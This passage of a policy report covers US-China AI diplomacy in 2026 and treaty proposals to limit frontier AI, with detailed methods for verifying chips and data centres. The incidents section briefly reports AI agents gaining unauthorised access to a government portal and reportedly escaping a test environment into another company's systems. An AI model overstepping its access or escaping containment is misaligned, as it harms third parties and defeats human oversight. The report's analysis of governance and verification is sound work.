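The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That passage does not mention AI, but such a memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military incident. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

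Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording covers a single drone strike, but the other two may not.

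The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the leaders, and does not mention military use. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. The Chinese account of the September summit listed the AI dialogue as an agreement, so the omission of a military pledge in November is a reason to be cautious about how firm that pledge is.

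### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. Accounts of Bessent's speech on 10 November differ on how far the dialogue had progressed. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the United States "has begun" the dialogue, while *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that the two countries were "currently establishing" it. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report of his comments afterwards mentions a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session.

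There is no public evidence that the incident channel works yet. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz points out that the governments also haven't explained which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other.

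Recent incidents show why those details matter. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia needed a warning, which a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have provided. Tsinghua CISS cites another case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies are American, so the US government might have seen no reason to tell China. The channel would be most clearly useful if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other without orders, because the victim might think the attack was deliberate.

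Crisis lines between the United States and China have often failed when they were needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In an article on the 2024 talks, China-US Focus cited such failures as a reason to doubt that an AI hotline would be worth much.

Regular meetings may work better than an emergency hotline. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which U.S. and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. Even so, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest U.S. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and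 they did not resume until 2024.

### What each commitment requires

| Commitment | What each side has promised | Whether the other can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear statement, 2024** | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Not without access to command systems | AI in early warning, planning and advice |
| **AI dialogue, September 2026** | To meet and exchange views | Yes, by seeing who attends | Whether anything follows from the talks |
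| **Incident channel, September 2026** | To set up a means of communication | Yes, with a test message, but a hidden incident may stay hidden | Which incidents to report, and how soon |
| **Military decisions, November 2026 (Bessent's account)** | To involve a human in at least major operations | Neither side has explained how | Smaller operations, and how much the human must do |

These are political promises with no published penalties, and a later government could drop them. The last promise is also the hardest to interpret. An officer who approves a computer's list of 100 targets after looking at each for five seconds is "involved" in the decision, but may have no real chance to catch a mistake. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has said how the pledge would work. In the United States, the military would have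 to enforce the pledge, because the Pentagon has refused to let a supplier prohibit autonomous weapons by contract.

These commitments do not limit the size of the models either country trains, the chips it buys or the weights its companies publish. Disputes over these issues continued through the autumn. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their differences over AI chips and export controls.

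### Agreements among larger groups of countries

More countries have joined the international AI summits, but their statements have become less specific about danger. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and not to release models whose risks they could not keep within limits. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment and public benefit. About 60 countries signed its statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, the United States, Britain and China all signed a non-binding declaration in Delhi, which was mainly about wider access to AI and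 its economic benefits.

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM, covers military AI. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for responsible use, including human responsibility for AI weapons. The United States and China both declined. Bessent described a pledge in November that resembled the one both countries had declined to sign with others nine months earlier.

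The most practical cooperation has been among national testing institutes. A network of them first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Union, to develop common ways of testing models. China was not a member. The members' priorities then shifted towards national security. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became CAISI, with hacking, biological weapons and foreign models among its main concerns. That December the network replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measurement and evaluation. The institutes can still do useful joint work, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, showed, but those tests involved cooperation between allies rather than rivals.

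In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes both the United States and China, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research and cannot issue rules. The resolution restricts both bodies to non-military AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach.

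In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). This gives China a group of countries in which it has more influence than in the American-led network, without requiring it to restrict its own developers.

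### Why the agreements are so thin

One explanation is that rivals can cooperate only on dangers they share. Chinese specialists often recommend limiting cooperation to such dangers. A scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow topics, such as methods of testing models and ways to report incidents. The nuclear statement and the incident channel fit this explanation, because an accidental war would hurt both countries and preventing it gives neither an advantage. But Washington and Beijing also share an interest in keeping criminals and terrorists from using AI to attack banks or make pathogens, and they have announced no joint measures to do so. One reason may be that the burden would be unequal, since a ban on publishing dangerous model weights would mainly affect Chinese start-ups.

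Another possible cause is the difficulty of verification. China-US Focus argues that even parallel promises by the two governments would be hard to check and enforce. The existing commitments are consistent with this, since none requires inspectors. But the difficulty of verification cannot explain every missing commitment. A promise not to publish the weights of certain models would be unusually easy to monitor, because anyone can see whether a company has published them. There is also no public record of the two governments discussing a limit on frontier models and then failing to agree on inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the atomic bomb in 1946.

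The dialogue may not be meant for negotiating limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement over the dialogue's purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Paul Triolo expects no arms control but thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. Brookings considers both goals too ambitious for the next stage.

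Governments' own statements suggest that they mainly want to keep their freedom of action. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had earlier dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state media called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The head of the American delegation in Delhi said his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States also voted against a United Nations panel on AI. A lack of verification is unlikely to explain that vote, because the panel can only write reports.

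This preference comes partly from the rivalry. Trump does not want guardrails because he fears losing a lead over China. He might accept limits if he were confident they would hold China back equally, and better verification could give him that confidence. At present, though, leaders publicly justify their positions by the need to stay ahead and seldom mention inspections.

A more favourable reading is that state control made the agreements possible. Leaders now have something to trade, since Trump can license chip exports and Xi can decide whether Chinese companies may import the chips or publish their models. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and American officials can contribute more to that exchange now that developers show them new models early. An incident channel similarly depends on companies telling their governments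 about incidents in time to pass on a warning.

The history gives this reading only limited support. The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement came before the United States gained most of its present influence over developers, and nuclear weapons were already under state control. The published terms of the H200 licences included no limit on Chinese models. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests he did not see it as part of a trade.

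China's progress may explain the talks better than either government's control over its companies. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say Washington asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They have an interest in saying so, but Berkowitz also sees the September agreement as acknowledging that the two countries are serious competitors. A government has little reason to bargain when it is far ahead, and more reason to worry about accidents on both sides when it expects its rival to have similar systems soon.

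## Proposals for treaties that limit frontier AI, and how they would be verified

The promises that the United States and China have exchanged do not limit what AI either country may build. Researchers have proposed treaties that would set such limits. The proposals range from a group of countries that keeps frontier AI from all others to a worldwide halt on its development. Any of these treaties would need a way to detect violations.

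### Three designs

Emery‑Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of agreement. They also consider a possibility that needs no agreement, in which one state gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it.

| | Non-proliferation | Verified limits | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives up what** | States outside a small club give up building frontier AI and get access to its benefits | Every state, including the leaders, stops at an agreed limit | Every state leaves frontier development to one international body |
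| **What inspectors check** | Mainly chips that cross borders | What each state does inside its own data centres | Whether anyone else has enough chips to compete |
| **Why a state that controls its developers might accept** | It keeps its lead | It fears where the race is heading | It ends the race without exposing every training run |
| **Why it might refuse** | Its strongest rivals remain unrestrained | It loses its lead and reveals secrets | A rival might capture the body |

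Non-proliferation requires the least from the states that could block a treaty, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider it the most feasible design. The United States can impose part of it alone, as it does with chip export controls. Cheating is also less of a threat to members, because the tenth state to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But members are tempted to sell to excluded countries and to excuse violations by friendly states. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict committee through which Western states had controlled exports. Members of an AI treaty would also have to stop their companies from publishing the weights of their best models, which neither the United States nor China does now.

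Such a treaty would not limit the race among club members. That was tolerable with nuclear weapons because an extra warhead was worth little to a country that could already retaliate after any attack. But if each stronger AI model continues to bring a further advantage, members will keep taking risks to get it.

Verified limits would restrain the club too. Before signing, a government would want to know whether it could detect cheating and intervene before the cheater built something decisive, and where it would stand if the treaty collapsed. A collapse would be a problem for China because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and could resume training from a stronger position. Under the treaty, though, the United States would have to give up its lead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also warn that a cap might keep several countries level with one another, all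 close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

The proposal for an international monopoly derives from the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946. Any sufficiently large cluster outside the international body would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. To stop any one country from taking it over, the body could require digital keys from several powers before its computers began a large training run. It could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. A government that only regulates its developers could order them to transfer their largest training runs to the body. A government with its own secret project would probably be the hardest to persuade, because it would have to hand over a military asset.

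### Whether great powers give up powerful weapons

Emery‑Xu and colleagues claim that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, an apparent exception, fits this claim because those weapons could harm the side that used them, and British analysts thought they would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The treaty also provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences fits the claim too. The defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

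Two treaties in the paper's own appendix contradict its statement that great powers have never accepted invasive monitoring. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the United States and Russia both joined, has what the appendix calls an "intrusive verification regime". Both treaties are consistent with the paper's claim about substitutes, because the powers kept alternatives such as missiles on submarines and aircraft in the first case and nuclear weapons in the second.

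The claim is also hard to disprove, because a historian can nearly always find some substitute afterwards. Its relevance to AI depends on what leaders believe they would be giving up. Biological weapons were easier to renounce partly because they endangered their owners. People who want to halt superintelligence think it would endanger its owners too, and a government that agreed would see much less to lose in a ban.

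### An atomic agency and a chip treaty for AI

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. Like the IAEA, the agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the technology's benefits. It would first check that companies had published what they promised, then monitor data centres remotely, and eventually send auditors to the largest ones. Belfield expects this to take a long time; the IAEA produced its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding.

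The chip agreement would give the agency some power, because members of the agreement would sell large quantities of leading AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind even if it kept the chips it already had. The restriction would also be narrow, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a leading AI chip. A register of these chips could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

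Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, because of the general hostility between the two powers, China's objections to the export controls and American fear of espionage. The threat to withhold chips would put more pressure on a country such as Saudi Arabia, which imports them and has no chip industry of its own, than on China, which has already turned down many of the H200s it could have bought. The two institutions could therefore spread common standards among allies for years without restraining America's main rival.

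### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft agreement to halt frontier AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, both of which would sit on its executive council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², but people could keep using existing AI. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

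These limits are far below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. South Korea's A.X K1, a national model well behind the leaders, used roughly twice the permitted amount. Many middle powers would therefore have to consent to such a treaty or be pressured into it. Scher and colleagues accept sanctions for that purpose and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

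Scher and colleagues argue that narrower deals would not last. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They concede that their own treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who expects AI companies to learn to control superintelligence in time, has much less reason to accept them.

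Because better methods could get around limits on computing power, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training as an example of research that would make cheating easier, since a violator could use it to spread a training run over many small sites. A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large clusters, because a few people can work on an idea with little that would show up in satellite images.

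### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would have to confirm that a country had declared all its large data centres. They could start at the chip factories, since making the most advanced chips depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-speed memory. A register could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal which building it is in.

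Inspectors could look for data centres by their cooling and electricity use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which look out of place at a building of only 2,000 square metres. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

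Electricity records become less useful in the same way. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories, like data centres, draw steady power all day. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt boundary comes from one study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a state deliberately hiding a site could defeat methods that work on ordinary data centres. Even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips is hard to rule out completely.

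### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

The time a hidden cluster needs to break a treaty is

time = limit on operations ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training uses 40 per cent of that speed, as in the earlier estimate for the H200, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a cluster of 1,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁷. The cluster would reach a total of 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

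| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. This helps explain their rule on small groups of chips, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit. The treaty relies on knowing where chips are because searching for buildings would find the clusters too late or not at all.

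Other drafts set limits that are easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten list two with an absolute ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than a limit of 10²⁴. To break that ceiling, a violator would need a very large site for most of a year. But the higher ceiling also permits much stronger models, and it would protect less over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in under seven years.

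A cheat could also split training across ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips, each hard for satellites to spot, and match the total of the 10,000-chip cluster in the table. Slow connections between the sites would waste some computing power, so training would take longer than the table shows. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that limits will become harder to enforce as developers learn to train with slower connections between chips.

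### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check how the owners use them, and they have to do this without copying the owners' models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do it.

Security features built into a chip could make it record its work, and a trusted program would compare that record with the owner's declaration. Inspectors could instead attach devices to the cables between chips and examine the data passing through. A less direct method uses power meters to estimate a data centre's total computation. The owner declares its training runs, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the repeated parts match and the declared work adds up to the estimated total, little computing power is left over for a secret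 run.

The people involved are another source of evidence. A large training run needs engineers, managers and technicians, any of whom might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview.

| Method | How ready it is | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip register** | Could start now with new chips | Old stock, theft in transit and, much later, secret factories |
| **Satellites and power records** | Work now on large, undisguised sites | Small sites or deliberate concealment |
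| **Records kept by chips** | Need research and perhaps replacement chips | A weakness that the chip's supplier planted |
| **Devices on cables** | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware | Tampering, or data disguised as permitted work |
| **Power meters and repeated training** | Need research, sensors and trusted clusters | Fake training data, or a run small enough to hide in the measurement error |
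| **Inspectors on site** | Can confirm now that chips are switched off | Refusal of access, or an undeclared site |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Mostly ready now | A small, loyal or frightened staff |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these methods so that each covers weaknesses in the others. For now, a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based checks, many of which nobody has yet built or tested against serious opponents. Governments would probably have to wait years before they could rely on them. Switching chips off is the simplest thing to verify, which helps a treaty that halts training but not one that lets data centres keep serving customers.

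### Fewer sites, but more to hide

A state-run project might concentrate its frontier training at one or two very large sites. Inspectors could find these sites more easily than the many data centres where commercial developers mix training with work for customers, and they would have fewer organisations to watch.

The site itself would be more sensitive. Shells still work after an inspector counts them, but a cyber weapon may become useless once a rival learns which flaw it exploits, as Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out. A classified project might keep such weapons on the same computers as the models the treaty covers, which would make the trade-off between transparency and security acute.

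Classification also undermines the verification methods that could be used soonest. A government chooses the staff of a secret project for their loyalty and can imprison them for talking. Company employees have more freedom to speak, and a government can let an outside body monitor a company without opening a military base. For this reason, Emery‑Xu and colleagues think verified limits are more manageable while private firms lead the research, though they doubt that governments will leave the firms in charge.

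Checks that report only whether a run stayed within the limit could reduce the conflict. But each side would have to understand the equipment well enough to trust it, and that knowledge would also make tampering easier. Joint design and testing would have to solve this problem before either government let the equipment near its most secret work.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, instead propose a cartel whose standards would make military AI systems recognisable. Companies might adopt the standards to charge governments higher prices, keep access to profitable markets and get state help with the cost. If military AI ran on separate hardware, inspectors could visit civilian data centres without seeing it. But a state could then move forbidden training to the military sites, so a treaty limiting frontier models would still need some check on those sites, such as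 a cap on their chips.

How good verification must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Emery‑Xu and colleagues worry that a single successful violation could give the violator so much power that retaliation would come too late. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that advanced AI would let a state destroy a prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. If he is right, governments could accept slower detection, because a state that cheated would still face a rival with nuclear weapons.

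### Safety research that rivals can share

Governments could develop verification tools together before they agree on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that verification methods and shared protocols are the most suitable subjects for such research.

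Verification is a good candidate for joint work because both sides need to trust the result. American and Chinese engineers could try to break the same tamper-proof case or power meter without revealing how either country trains its models. Shared tests of dangerous abilities are riskier. The other side may learn something about attacking power grids from a detailed test of whether a model can do so, and the scores show where a model is strong. Bessent hopes the two governments will exchange testing methods, but secrecy could obstruct that sooner than it would obstruct joint work on meters.

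### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law banning superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

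The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. The American ban would not have to wait for a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so a lot would depend on how quickly an international agreement followed.

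Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that nobody should build a system that might escape human control. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, works on safety at OpenAI and said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight.

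The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That objection has some force, because today's best models already match people on many tasks and the summary does not define "broad range". A limit on the number of operations used in training would be easier for a company to follow, but it would be a less direct measure of danger. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

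Other critics reject the international half of the plan. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written before the bill appeared, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in general. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty on American companies while the Chinese Communist Party lets Chinese companies break it. They also think slowing everyone down would favour China, because it is behind. Their main historical example is Germany's rearmament after the First World War, which other governments knew about and did not stop.

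That example shows that detecting a violation is useless if nobody will act on it, and better sensors cannot solve that problem. The argument about cheating is weaker as a reason to reject every treaty, because it assumes that inspectors would find nothing, which depends on the limit and the methods chosen. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny chips to China, but the United States would then have to track where chips go after they leave the factory, which requires much the same register as a treaty would.
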